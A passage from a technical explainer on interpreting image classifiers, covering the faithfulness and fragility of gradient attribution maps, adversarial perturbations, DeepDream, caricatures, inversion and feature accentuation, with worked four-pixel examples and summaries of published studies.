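The gradient is w in each block, wherever the digit is. It correctly describes the score's sensitivity, because adding a digit to either block would change the score. But it does not show which block supplied the evidence in this image.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps can identify a cue that a network has learned to use. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the dataset, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In a second version it appeared on half of each class, and in a third it never appeared.

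The networks trained with the informative watermark used it. On test images with the same imbalance, the area under the ROC curve was 0.92, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. It fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

Clark and colleagues then applied DeconvNet, integrated gradients, two versions of LRP and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines. They measured the ratio of the average attribution in the watermarked area to the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when a watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, however they had trained the network. The presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had been trained with an informative or an uninformative watermark explained only 2% to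 3%.

This is strong evidence that a map highlighting a watermark does not show that the network has learned a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that the maps were unfaithful, because a network can respond to a cue that contains no information about the class. Networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on images with one, so the watermark evidently affected their outputs. To tell whether the maps were unfaithful or the networks were responding to an uninformative cue, one would also have to measure how each network's score changes when the watermark is added or removed.

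Some of the effect comes from the methods. Clark and colleagues reversed the image encoding so that dark pixels had large values, and retrained the networks. The watermark, which brightens the photograph, then received less attribution than before from Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, and from integrated gradients for two of the three kinds of training. Methods that multiply by the pixel's distance from a reference value should behave this way. Clark and colleagues did not test plain input gradients, which involve no such multiplication, and they took absolute values throughout, which discarded the signs.

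### Changing the map with imperceptible edits

A map can also change when the photograph and the predicted class appear to stay the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed this in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, steered maps towards patterns of their own choosing. An attack of this kind searches for a small change δ to the photograph x that minimises

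‖m(x + δ) − m*‖² + γ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

Here m is the map, m* is the attacker's target map, f is the network's output, and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. Following the gradient of this expression requires the derivative of a gradient map. In a ReLU network, that derivative is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search.

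In the four-pixel network, no search is needed. For the photograph (0.9, 0.6, 0.21, 0.20), darkening the third pixel from 0.21 to 0.19 switches the second unit off. The score rises only from 1.48 to 1.5, but half the gradient map goes black.

Both maps in this example are correct. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that such attacks often reveal the fragility of the network rather than the attribution method. The network may treat images differently even when they look alike to a person. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused the network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. They propose comparing maps only between images that are close together and have similar class scores.

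This is a fairer way to compare attribution methods, although two images can have the same score for different reasons. But it is little help to someone who needs the map as evidence. If the person who supplies a photograph can change its map without visibly changing the photograph, the map can't settle a dispute, whether the network or the method makes this possible.

### The impossibility theorem

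*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. The theorem concerns methods that, like integrated gradients, satisfy completeness and are also linear, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. It applies when the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

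A model with one pixel shows why. Take a baseline of 0, an image with the value 1, and two possible scores:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = 3x − 4 relu(x − 0.5)

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so any complete method gives the pixel an attribution of 1 in both models. But at the image, f₁ has a slope of 1 and f₂ has a slope of −1, so slightly brightening the pixel raises the first score and lowers the second. The attribution does not reflect this difference.

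The same problem arises for larger images if the attribution method is linear. The difference h = f₂ − f₁ depends on only one pixel and is zero at both the baseline and the image. A complete method that gives zero to pixels with no effect must therefore give every pixel zero for h. By linearity, adding h to any network's score leaves the attribution map unchanged, but it lowers the derivative with respect to that one pixel by 2.

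The theorem doesn't rule out useful attributions for a restricted class of models. For example, if the score is a weighted sum of pixels, integrated gradients gives each pixel its weight times its difference from the baseline, and one can recover the weight from that. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain input gradients, because they are not complete. They correctly give the slope of the score at the image, but the slope only describes the effect of small changes. One can answer a precise question, such as whether removing a watermark would change the predicted class, by making the change and running the network again.

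### Whether maps help people

A faithful map may still fail to help the person who looks at it. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo, who led the randomisation study, worked with Muelly and colleagues to train networks that relied on artificial cues. They tested whether explanations would reveal a cue that the user didn't already know about. The methods were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

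One of the main reasons for making a gradient map is to find unknown shortcuts. Someone who already suspects that the network relies on a watermark can look for it in the map, but can also remove it from the photograph and rerun the network. Without a suspicion, they have to notice that a bright area is significant, and a shortcut such as a blurred background may not produce a distinct bright area.

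In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) measured understanding by how well people could predict a network's answers. Their experiments had 1,150 participants and covered three realistic situations. The benefit of attribution maps varied widely between situations, so a map that helps with one task may be no use for another.

People may find a map useful even if it doesn't improve their decisions. Poolpol and colleagues mention a study in which radiologists considered attention-based maps useful, but this does not show that their diagnoses improved. Kuturin and colleagues ran no study with moderators, so it is unknown whether their maps would improve decisions about suspicious photographs.

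### A test protocol

Before running the tests, fix the target, the method and its settings, so that the results can't influence these choices. Then:

1. **Randomise all the weights and recompute the map.** Compare signed maps where the sign has a meaning. If the map hardly changes, it mostly reflects the photograph or the architecture. Try a task for which a trained network should attend to only part of the image, and if the map still doesn't change, stop using the method for this network.
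2. **Remove the highest-ranked pixels.** Check first that the output responds to the image. Use at least two replacements, and compare the map with random, central and edge-detector maps. If it does no better than these, there is no evidence that it identifies influential pixels. If the verdict depends on the replacement, report both results and do not rank the methods.
3. **Plant a cue.** Train one copy of the network with an informative watermark and another with an uninformative one, and confirm by adding and removing the watermark that only the first copy relies on it. If the maps highlight the watermark equally in both, they can't be used to diagnose shortcuts.
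4. **Make small edits to the photograph.** Compress it again or add faint noise, and keep the copies whose class scores stay close to the original. If the map changes greatly, do not rely on its details, and do not use it as evidence where someone has a motive to manipulate it.
5. **Test the people who will use the map.** Ask them to predict the network's answers or find a planted fault, with and without the map. If the map makes no difference, it is not useful for that task, even if it passed every other test.

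## Changing a photograph by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent from a photograph aims to show what a network responds to by exaggerating it, which a gradient map cannot do. With the photograph I₀ as the seed image, one repeats the update

I ← I + η ∂T/∂I

where T is the target and η is the step size. After each step, the program clips any pixel value that has left the valid range.

Gradients can be much larger for one target or photograph than for another, so fixing the length of each step is convenient. If g is the gradient and s is the step length, the update becomes I ← I + s g/‖g‖.

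For the four-pixel photograph (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2), the gradient (3, 3, −2, 2) has a length of √26, or about 5.1. A step of length 0.1 adds about (0.059, 0.059, −0.039, 0.039) to the pixels and raises the score from 0.90 to 1.41, an increase of 0.1 × 5.1 = 0.51. No other change of the same length would raise it more. The table shows the results of further steps, with pixel values clipped to the range 0 to 1.

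| Steps | Image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.20) | 0.90 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.66, 0.46, 0.24) | 1.41 |
| 4 | (1.00, 0.84, 0.34, 0.36) | 2.51 |
| 7 | (1.00, 1.00, 0.34, 0.36) | 3.00 |

At the fourth step the third pixel falls below the fourth, which switches the second unit off. The gradient becomes (3, 3, 0, 0), so the last two pixels stop changing. The highest score any image in this range can reach is 3. Many other starting photographs would also bring the first two pixels to 1. Only the last two still depend on the seed. If they had started at 0.9 and 0.6, they would have ended near 0.75. After a long run, the altered image resembles the photograph mainly where changes to the pixels have little effect on the target.

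### Large effects from invisible changes

On a real photograph, this simple procedure can raise the score enormously without producing anything to look at. The reason is the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose these run from 0 to 1 and the average size of a derivative is 0.01, a figure chosen for illustration. Moving every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital photograph, in whichever direction raises the score gives a total change of about

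(1/255) Σ_i |g_i| = 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

If the other class scores stay the same, raising a class's score by 5.9 multiplies its odds by about 365. A probability of 1% would become 79%, although no person could see the difference between the two images. The real increase in the score would differ somewhat, because some ReLUs switch on or off as the image changes.

Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less. If every value moves by 1/255 in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel. With derivatives of equal size, the typical change in the score is only 0.015, smaller than the change from gradient ascent by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. Gradient ascent works because it finds a very unusual pattern in which all the tiny contributions have the same sign.

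Such a pattern is an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for people to notice that greatly alters the network's output. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, recount that Szegedy and colleagues had found perturbations that could change a network's predicted class to any class they chose. This seemed to conflict with evidence that a network's early layers retain an accurate record of the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that both findings can hold because adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images. They also thought that making a network's responses more regular might avoid the problem, which is roughly the aim of training a robust model.

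### One procedure for visualisations and attacks

Zhu and Cangelosi used gradient ascent on class scores both to visualise classes and to mislead classifiers. They applied the same framework to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and tried the attack on the transformer and one of the convolutional networks, ResNet50V2. To make a network assign a photograph I₀ to a wrong class t, they looked for the image that solves

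maximise over I:  S_t(I) − λ TV(I − I₀), with |I_i − I₀,i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The total variation (TV) term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels in the change rather than in the whole image, so it discourages speckled changes without blurring the photograph. The constant ε is the furthest any pixel value may move from its starting value. If a step takes a value beyond this limit, the program moves it back to the limit. With ε = 0.01, for example, a pixel that started at 0.50 and would have reached 0.53 is set to 0.51.

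Thirty steps were enough to make the networks classify a ladybug as a monarch butterfly, a monarch butterfly as a pineapple and a pineapple as a ladybug. ε was 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255) for ResNet50V2 and 0.05 (about 13 levels) for the transformer. The transformer's perturbations formed a grid, possibly because that network divides the image into square patches.

The visualisations also came from gradient ascent, but with different restrictions:

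| | Visualisation | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Class score or hidden channel | Score of a wrong class |
| Starting point | Random values | A photograph |
| What the search adjusts | The strengths of the waves that add up to the image | Pixel values |
| Random shifts, rescaling and rotation | At every step | None |
| Limit on the change | None | ε for each pixel value |
| Number of steps | 1,000 | 30 |

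Both searches use the input gradient, but one produces a picture of a butterfly and the other produces faint noise that the network classifies as a butterfly. We therefore cannot tell from a high score alone whether an image contains anything recognisable. Several restrictions differ between the two searches, so we also cannot tell which matters most. Zhu and Cangelosi show only three photographs to demonstrate the attack and give no success rates, so the larger limit for the transformer is weak evidence for their suggestion that it may be more robust.

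### A tight limit or a loose one

An adversarial perturbation shows that a network's score is extremely sensitive to a certain faint pattern. But it is a poor explanation of the network's response to the original photograph, because the photograph didn't contain that pattern.

*Feature Accentuation* observes that allowing larger changes, the obvious remedy, had not worked for ordinary networks without a separate image generator. The image did not visibly change when the search had to stay close to the photograph, and unnatural hallucinations appeared all over it when the search could move further, so neither result explains anything about the photograph.

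A limit of medium strength does not solve the problem either, and the linear approximation suggests why. Let d be the change to the photograph, and suppose the search maximises the increase in the score minus a penalty on the squared length of the change:

g · d − μ‖d‖²

The derivative with respect to d is g − 2μd, so the best change is d = g/(2μ). Halving the penalty weight μ doubles every entry of d but leaves the pattern the same. If the gradient looks like speckle, a weaker penalty gives the same speckle with more contrast.

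New structure can form once the image has changed enough to change the gradient. But the penalty on pixel distance treats every pixel alike, so nothing keeps the new structure on the part of the photograph that mattered. *Feature Accentuation* found that penalising pixel distance tended to produce faint patterns across the entire image, so it measures distance in a hidden layer instead.

### How DeepDream amplifies a layer

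DeepDream doesn't limit how far the image can change from the original photograph. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described it as a way to see what the different layers of a network detect. The user chooses a photograph and a layer, but no target class or hidden unit, and the program strengthens whatever that layer already responds to.

The notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, which accompanies the post and comes from Google's *deepdream* code repository, maximises the length of the vector of activations in the layer. If a_k is the activation of unit k, an equivalent target is half the squared length:

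T(I) = ½ Σ_k a_k(I)²

The half simplifies the gradient, which is

∂T/∂I = Σ_k a_k ∂a_k/∂I

Each unit's gradient is therefore weighted by its activation, so a unit with an activation of 4 has twice the influence of one with an activation of 2, and a unit with an activation of zero has none. Because the program recalculates these weights at every step, a feature that grows stronger gains more weight. If part of a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the first steps make it more like a bird, which increases the activations of the units that respond to birds, and the process can continue until a detailed bird appears.

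In the four-pixel photograph, the first unit has an activation of 0.5 and the second has an activation of 0.3. The gradient for DeepDream is

0.5 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 0, 1, −1) = (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, −0.3)

The gradient of the class score is (3, 3, −2, 2), so the third and fourth pixels each move in opposite directions under the two procedures. The second unit lowers the class score, but DeepDream still increases that unit's activation because its target depends only on the activations in the chosen layer, not on how later layers weight them. A DeepDream image may therefore exaggerate evidence against the predicted class as well as evidence for it.

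### Step size, jitter and image scales

The notebook lists three tricks that improve the images. The first rescales each step by dividing the gradient by its average absolute value and multiplying by 1.5, so pixel values change by an average of 1.5 levels out of 255 before any clipping.

The second is jitter. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a random distance of up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, then shifts it back afterwards. Pooling and striding leave regular grids in gradients. Without jitter, the same pixels receive the larger derivatives at every step, and the grid builds up in the image. Random shifts spread the larger derivatives over all the pixels, which helps to remove the grid.

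Mahendran and Vedaldi also used jitter when they maximised single units. They define the target as an average over random shifts, but draw only one shift per step because the averaging happens over many steps. In AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, jitter produced larger and crisper structures for the class "tree frog". Their shifts were much smaller than the notebook's, at most 7 pixels for a class score.

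The third trick is to repeat the ascent at several image sizes, which the notebook calls octaves. According to TensorFlow's tutorial *DeepDream*, using a single size gives a noisy, low-resolution result in which all the patterns have a similar scale. The notebook uses four sizes, each 1.4 times larger than the one before, so the smallest copy of a photograph 1,024 pixels wide is about 373 pixels wide. If a unit responds to an area 100 pixels wide, that area covers 27% of the width of the smallest copy but only 10% of the width of the full photograph. Ascent on the small copy therefore creates large patterns, and ascent on the larger copies adds finer detail to them.

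After ten steps at one size, the notebook subtracts the photograph to isolate the changes, enlarges them and adds them to the next larger copy of the photograph. This keeps the photograph sharp. TensorFlow's version shrinks the photograph to about 59% of its width and then repeatedly enlarges the altered image, which loses the original's finest detail. Comparing its output with the original would show this blurring as well as the effect of the ascent.

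The TensorFlow version also uses a different target, the average activation of two layers. This gives every active unit in a layer the same weight, however active it is. Anyone who presents a DeepDream image as evidence about a network should therefore state both the target and the layer used to produce it.

### A layer's repertoire

The choice of layer largely determines what appears in the image. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that lower layers tended to produce strokes and simple ornamental patterns, while higher layers produced complex features or whole objects. The training data also affect what appears. Their network was trained mostly on pictures of animals, and it produced animals in images of clouds.

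The photograph has some influence on the result. Horizons tended to turn into towers and pagodas, rocks and trees into buildings, and leaves into birds and insects. These are plausible continuations of the shapes in the photograph, so the early changes probably reflect features that it weakly activates. But a faint resemblance to a pagoda may have had no effect on how the network classified the landscape, and amplifying it greatly exaggerates its importance.

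According to the notebook, the original photograph eventually "becomes irrelevant" with more steps, and random noise can serve as the starting point instead. As a demonstration, the notebook runs the whole procedure 100 times, enlarging the image by about 5% after each run and using it as the next seed. Some patterns appear much more often than others, which suggests that many different images lead to the same few results.

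The notebook can also base the target on a second photograph, called the guide. For each position in the altered image, the program finds the position in the guide whose activations have the largest dot product with its own, and pushes the image's activations in the direction of that match. With a photograph of flowers as the guide, the same sky acquires different patterns. The network and the seed image are unchanged, so the hallucinated patterns must also depend on the target.

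DeepDream is therefore better evidence of the range of patterns a layer can detect than of the reason for one decision. Knowing that range can still be useful, because the generated images can reveal a problem that a developer had not suspected. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of dumbbells from noise, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it. But finding this problem did not require a photograph, and it does not show that an arm influenced the classification of any particular picture.

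### Caricatures based on the photograph's own features

Mahendran and Vedaldi developed a version of DeepDream that keeps a stronger connection to the photograph. They call it caricaturisation, because it exaggerates the patterns that a layer detects in the image. Let a(I) be the vector of activations in the chosen layer, and let a₀ = max(a(I₀), 0) be the photograph's activations with any negative values set to zero. Starting from the photograph, they solve

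maximise over I:  C (a(I) · a₀)/‖a₀‖² − R_norm(I) − R_TV(I)

The dot product weights each activation of the altered image by the same unit's activation in the photograph. Dividing by ‖a₀‖² makes this term equal to C at the start, and doubling every activation would make it 2C. The constant C sets the term's weight relative to the two penalties.

If the activations come from a ReLU, the first step of DeepDream and the first step of a caricature have the same direction, apart from the penalties, because both weight each unit by its activation in the photograph. In later steps, DeepDream also gives weight to any new feature that emerges, so a bird that grows out of a cloud contributes to the next step. A caricature keeps its original weights throughout, so a unit that was inactive in the photograph has a weight of zero even if the altered image activates it.

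The first penalty restrains extreme pixel values:

R_norm(I) = (1/(N B^α)) Σ_p ‖I_p‖^α

Here N is the number of pixels, and ‖I_p‖ is the length of the vector of red, green and blue values at pixel p, measured from the average training colour. B is a typical value of this length, which Mahendran and Vedaldi set to 80, and α is 6. A pixel of length B contributes 1 to the sum, one of half that length contributes 1/64, and one of twice that length contributes 64, so the penalty mostly affects extreme pixels. A hard limit also prevents any pixel from exceeding a length of 160.

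The second penalty is total variation:

R_TV(I) = (1/(N V^β)) Σ (d_right² + d_down²)^(β/2)

The sum is over every pixel and colour channel. Here d_right and d_down are the differences between a value and its neighbours to the right and below, and V is a typical size for such differences.

The exponent β determines how strongly the penalty discourages sharp edges relative to gradual ones. Suppose a row of pixels rises from 0 to 1. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 for a single jump and also 10 × 0.1 = 1 for ten steps of 0.1. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for the ten steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in their images. They used β = 2, which removed the spikes but made the images blurrier.

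Both penalties are smallest for a plain image of the average colour, and neither measures distance from the photograph. The photograph affects the result only as the starting point and through the weights a₀, so a caricature can still gain features where the photograph had none.

### Inversion and single units

Inversion uses the same two penalties for a different purpose. It tries to recover a photograph from its activations in one layer, by minimising

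C ‖a(I) − a₀‖²/‖a₀‖² + R_norm(I) + R_TV(I)

For inversion, a₀ is the full vector of activations, including negative values. The search starts from random noise, so everything specific to the photograph must come from the activations. If several images have the same activations, different starts may lead to different images. In the four-pixel network, (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1) both give the two units activations of 0.5 and 0.3, so inversion could return either. Differences between the results indicate what the layer has discarded. Making a caricature instead involves trying to push the activations beyond their original values.

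Maximising a single unit ignores combinations of units. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that many individual units in the middle and upper convolutional layers produced complex patterns with no clear meaning. They note that this is unsurprising if the network represents an object through several units that are active together. A caricature maximises all the units that are active in the photograph together, weighting each by its activation there.

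The table compares the methods on the four-pixel network. It leaves out the penalties and any rescaling of the steps.

| Method | Usual starting image | Weights on the two units | Direction at the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent on the class score | Photograph | 3 and −2 | (3, 3, −2, 2) |
| Maximising the first unit | Noise | 1 and 0 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| DeepDream | Photograph | Current activations, at first 0.5 and 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, −0.3) |
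| Caricature | Photograph | 0.5 and 0.3 throughout | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, −0.3) |
| Inversion | Noise | None; it matches the activations | None, because they already match |

Like DeepDream, a caricature strengthens the second unit even though that unit lowers the class score, because its target includes the photograph's activations but not their effects on the score. Multiplying each weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to its unit would include these effects. The weights would then be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.3 × −2 = −0.6, and the direction would be (1.5, 1.5, −0.6, 0.6), which raises the score through both units.

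### What the caricatures looked like in each layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi made caricatures of a photograph of a red fox with VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Caricatures from the first block of layers only made the colours more saturated. The second convolutional layer exaggerated long, straight structures, the fourth exaggerated round ones, and the fifth exaggerated the fox's head. The fully connected layers produced mixtures of fox heads, several of them in the background. Other photographs and a deeper network gave similar results.

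This progression from colours to parts of animals agrees with what Mordvintsev and colleagues saw in DeepDream images. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the caricatures by eye, from a few photographs, and did not test whether the exaggerated features had influenced the classification. The round structures in the fourth layer, for instance, might have been important for recognising the fox, or might have been active without affecting the result.

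They tested inversion more thoroughly. With weak enough penalties, the activations of the reconstructed images differed from the originals by 10% to 20%, even in the deepest layers of AlexNet. With a suitable penalty for each layer, AlexNet in most cases assigned more than 80% of the reconstructions the same class as the original photograph. In a study, 13 participants found reconstructions with at least a weak penalty easier to understand than those with none, and strong penalties helped most in the deepest layers. That is a good reason to use penalties, but it does not make the pictures more faithful, because the penalties add smoothness that the activations do not determine. A viewer therefore cannot attribute the smooth areas to the network.

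The inversions help explain the extra fox heads. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers preserved details of the original photograph, though less sharply in deeper layers. Those from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in different arrangements. For photographs of a spoonbill and a monkey, reconstructions from the deeper network's second fully connected layer showed several copies of the animal or its parts, at different positions and sizes. The network's activations for these scrambled images were close to those for the originals.

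A convolutional layer has a separate activation for each position, so the weights in a caricature specify where each feature should become stronger. The activations in a fully connected layer are not tied to positions. If they hardly change when a head moves, then adding a head in the background can raise the target as effectively as making the fox's head clearer. A person who saw only the caricature might conclude that the network had detected a fox among the leaves, but the extra heads may have appeared there because the target did not specify a location.

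## Feature accentuation step by step

Feature accentuation starts gradient ascent from a photograph, as DeepDream does, but is meant to strengthen one chosen target and leave unrelated parts of the photograph unchanged. *Feature Accentuation* shows that, with a penalty on distance from the photograph in an early hidden layer, the method can produce visible, natural-looking changes using an ordinary network and no separate image generator. The result also depends on the image representation, the transformations applied and the step size.

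### The procedure and its loss

1. Choose the target, such as a class score, a hidden unit or a direction in a layer.
2. Convert the photograph into Fourier coefficients, which describe it as a sum of waves, and start the search from these.
3. Draw a random crop and some random noise, and apply the same crop and noise to the altered image and the seed image.
4. Run both through the network. Record the target for the altered image, and the distance between the two images' activations in an early layer.
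5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several crops, average the results, and change the coefficients slightly to raise the target and lower the penalty.
6. Return to step 3 until the chosen number of steps is complete, then convert the coefficients back into an image.
7. Hide the parts of the altered image where the original photograph gave the target little support.

Steps 2 to 6 solve

maximise over z:  average over τ of [ T(τ(x)) − λ‖a(τ(x)) − a(τ(x₀))‖ ], where x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

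| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x₀, x | The seed image and the altered image |
| z | The numbers that the search adjusts, one complex number for each wave |
| w | Fixed weights that favour broad waves over fine ones; ⊙ multiplies matching entries |
| F⁻¹ | The inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves to give an image |
| τ | A random transformation, here a crop with added noise |
| T | The target, equal to the activations of the target's layer multiplied entry by entry by a direction v and summed |
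| a | The activations of the layer in which the penalty measures distance |
| λ | The weight of the penalty |

The process starts at the photograph if z is initially F(x₀) divided by w, where F is the forward transform. The paper gives the inverse transform here, which is probably a mistake, because the inverse turns waves into pixels.

Applying the same τ to both images means the penalty measures only the changes made by the search. If the program compared a crop of the altered image with the whole seed, the distance would be large even if the search had changed nothing.

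The direction v can specify many different targets. For a class score, v has a 1 for that class and 0 for every other. Putting 1 at one class and −1 at another gives the difference between their scores. In *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) fitted directions of 4,096 numbers in a layer of AlexNet to predict brain activity recorded by fMRI, then used them as v. When they accentuated a photograph of several people in a room towards the direction for a face-selective brain area, the faces became greatly exaggerated and the background hardly changed. With the direction for a scene-selective area, the people disappeared and the walls became more prominent.

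The photograph and the network were the same both times, so the results differed because of the direction. Reversing the sign of the target suppresses a feature instead of accentuating it. Prince and colleagues also used the difference between the directions for two scene-selective areas to raise the predicted activity of one and lower that of the other. The effect was relatively small, which is unsurprising because the two directions had a correlation of 0.92 in the person whose model they used.

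### Pixels, Fourier coefficients and MACO

*Feature Accentuation* found that optimising pixels directly tended to produce adversarial noise. Fourier coefficients can describe exactly the same images, but gradient ascent on them changes the image differently.

The weights w cause the difference. Suppose each weight is one over the wave's frequency. A wave with 16 cycles across the image then has a weight 8 times smaller than a wave with 2 cycles. The derivative with respect to z contains one factor of w, and converting z back into an image applies another. If the target is equally sensitive to both waves, a step of plain gradient ascent changes the finer wave 8² = 64 times less than the coarser one. The Adam optimiser divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which removes one of the two factors and reduces the ratio to about 8.

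This discourages speckle without blurring the photograph, because the starting coefficients already reproduce all its fine detail. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient reinforces them over many steps.

Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) restricts the search further. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* because Fourier weights no longer kept high frequencies out of visualisations of deep networks. When they used those weights to visualise all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer, the images had much more energy at high frequencies than real photographs.

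MACO writes each coefficient as

z = r e^(iφ)

where the magnitude r is the strength of the wave and the phase φ determines where its bright and dark bands fall. The search changes only φ. For generic visualisations, Fel and colleagues set r to the average magnitudes of natural images. Feature accentuation uses the magnitudes of the seed photograph.

MACO fixes the magnitudes and optimises only the phases, partly because human recognition depends more on phase than on magnitude. But this severely restricts how much it can exaggerate a feature. The magnitudes alone determine the sum of the squared pixel values, so MACO cannot raise the image's total contrast at any frequency. It can strengthen the stripes on an animal only by reducing contrast of the same frequency elsewhere in the picture.

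This may explain why MACO gave slightly noisier images with less contrast in the accentuation experiments, which used InceptionV1. *Feature Accentuation* recommends Fourier coefficients for most purposes and suggests MACO for deeper networks.

### Measuring distance in a hidden layer

A penalty on pixel distance allows faint patterns all over the image. The paper illustrates why with two plain grey images of slightly different brightness and a third that alternates between the two greys in stripes. To a person, the plain images look nearly identical and the stripes stand out, but by pixel distance the striped image lies between the other two.

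Four pixels are enough to check this:

| Image | Pixel values | Differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Darker | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Lighter | (0.52, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Striped | (0.50, 0.52, 0.50, 0.52) | (0.02, −0.02, 0.02) |

Measured by pixel values, the darker and lighter images are 0.04 apart, but the striped image is only 0.028 from either. Edge detectors respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. Measured by those differences, the darker and lighter images are identical, and the striped image is 0.035 from both.

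Early layers of image networks contain many edge detectors, and the researchers found that the striped image was also far from the plain ones in these layers' representations. A penalty computed in such a layer is therefore large for faint stripes. When the researchers subtracted the seed from the altered image, the background changes had visible patterns with the pixel penalty but were smooth with the hidden-layer penalty.

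Measuring distance at the layer also helps because, in a network without connections that bypass it, a change to the photograph can affect a later target only by changing the layer's activations. The penalty applies directly to that change. It makes adversarial perturbations harder to produce than a pixel penalty does, but doesn't rule them out, since later layers may still amplify a small difference.

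Early layers of InceptionV1 gave similar results, but late layers led to distorted images. A late layer may have nearly the same activations for an animal and for a rearranged version of it, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions showed. The penalty then does little to prevent the rearrangement.

The class experiments used the layer mixed3a. For AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, the researchers chose the ReLU layer closest to a quarter of the network's depth. The best layer for the penalty also seems to depend on where the target is. If the target and the penalty are in the same layer, raising the target necessarily increases the penalised distance, so a hidden target should normally be in a later layer than the penalty.

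### Crops, noise and step size

The program resizes each crop to a size the network can process. With a seed of 224 by 224 pixels, a crop 5% as wide as the seed is only about 11 pixels wide, but the network processes it as a whole image. Small crops therefore sharpen fine details. When all the crops are small, the search fills the picture with tiny hallucinations, because it can raise the target by drawing a miniature object in each patch. Mixing small and large crops in every step gave the best balance.

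MACO originally took crops more often from the centre of the image. Feature accentuation takes them uniformly across the image, which makes sense because a photograph's important detail may be near the edge.

Single hidden units need less extreme cropping, because a unit at one position responds to a limited area and a very small crop can remove most of what that area contained. For units in the layer mixed4e, the researchers used crops of at least 60% of the image.

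Adding noise is optional. A moderate amount seemed to concentrate the changes in fewer places, possibly because averaging over noisy copies smooths the gradient, as in SmoothGrad. With too much noise, the penalty dominates and the photograph doesn't visibly change.

Feature accentuation needs a lower learning rate than a search that starts from noise. Adam's first steps change each coefficient by roughly the learning rate, however small its gradient is. This is harmless when the coefficients are random, but it can destroy a photograph within a few steps. The paper reports that an image that moves far from the original at the start may never return, even with the penalty pulling it back.

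The class experiments accentuated 1,751 correctly classified ImageNet photographs from 50 classes with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | InceptionV1 |
| Target | Score of the correct class |
| Image representation | Fourier coefficients |
| Transformations per step | 16 |
| Crop size | 0.05 to 0.99 of the image |
| Noise | Gaussian and uniform, standard deviation 0.02, for pixel values from 0 to 1 |
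| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.05 |
| Steps | 100 |
| Layer for the penalty | mixed3a |
| λ | 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, compared with one another |

One altered image takes 100 × 16 = 1,600 forward and backward passes. The program also runs the transformed seed through the early layers each time. The total is about as much computation as 32 SmoothGrad maps with 50 copies each, so feature accentuation suits a few puzzling photographs better than a whole dataset.

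### Finding a useful value of λ

A large λ leaves the photograph unchanged, and a tiny one gives the same result as no penalty, so only values in between are useful. The four-pixel network shows where the upper limit on λ comes from.

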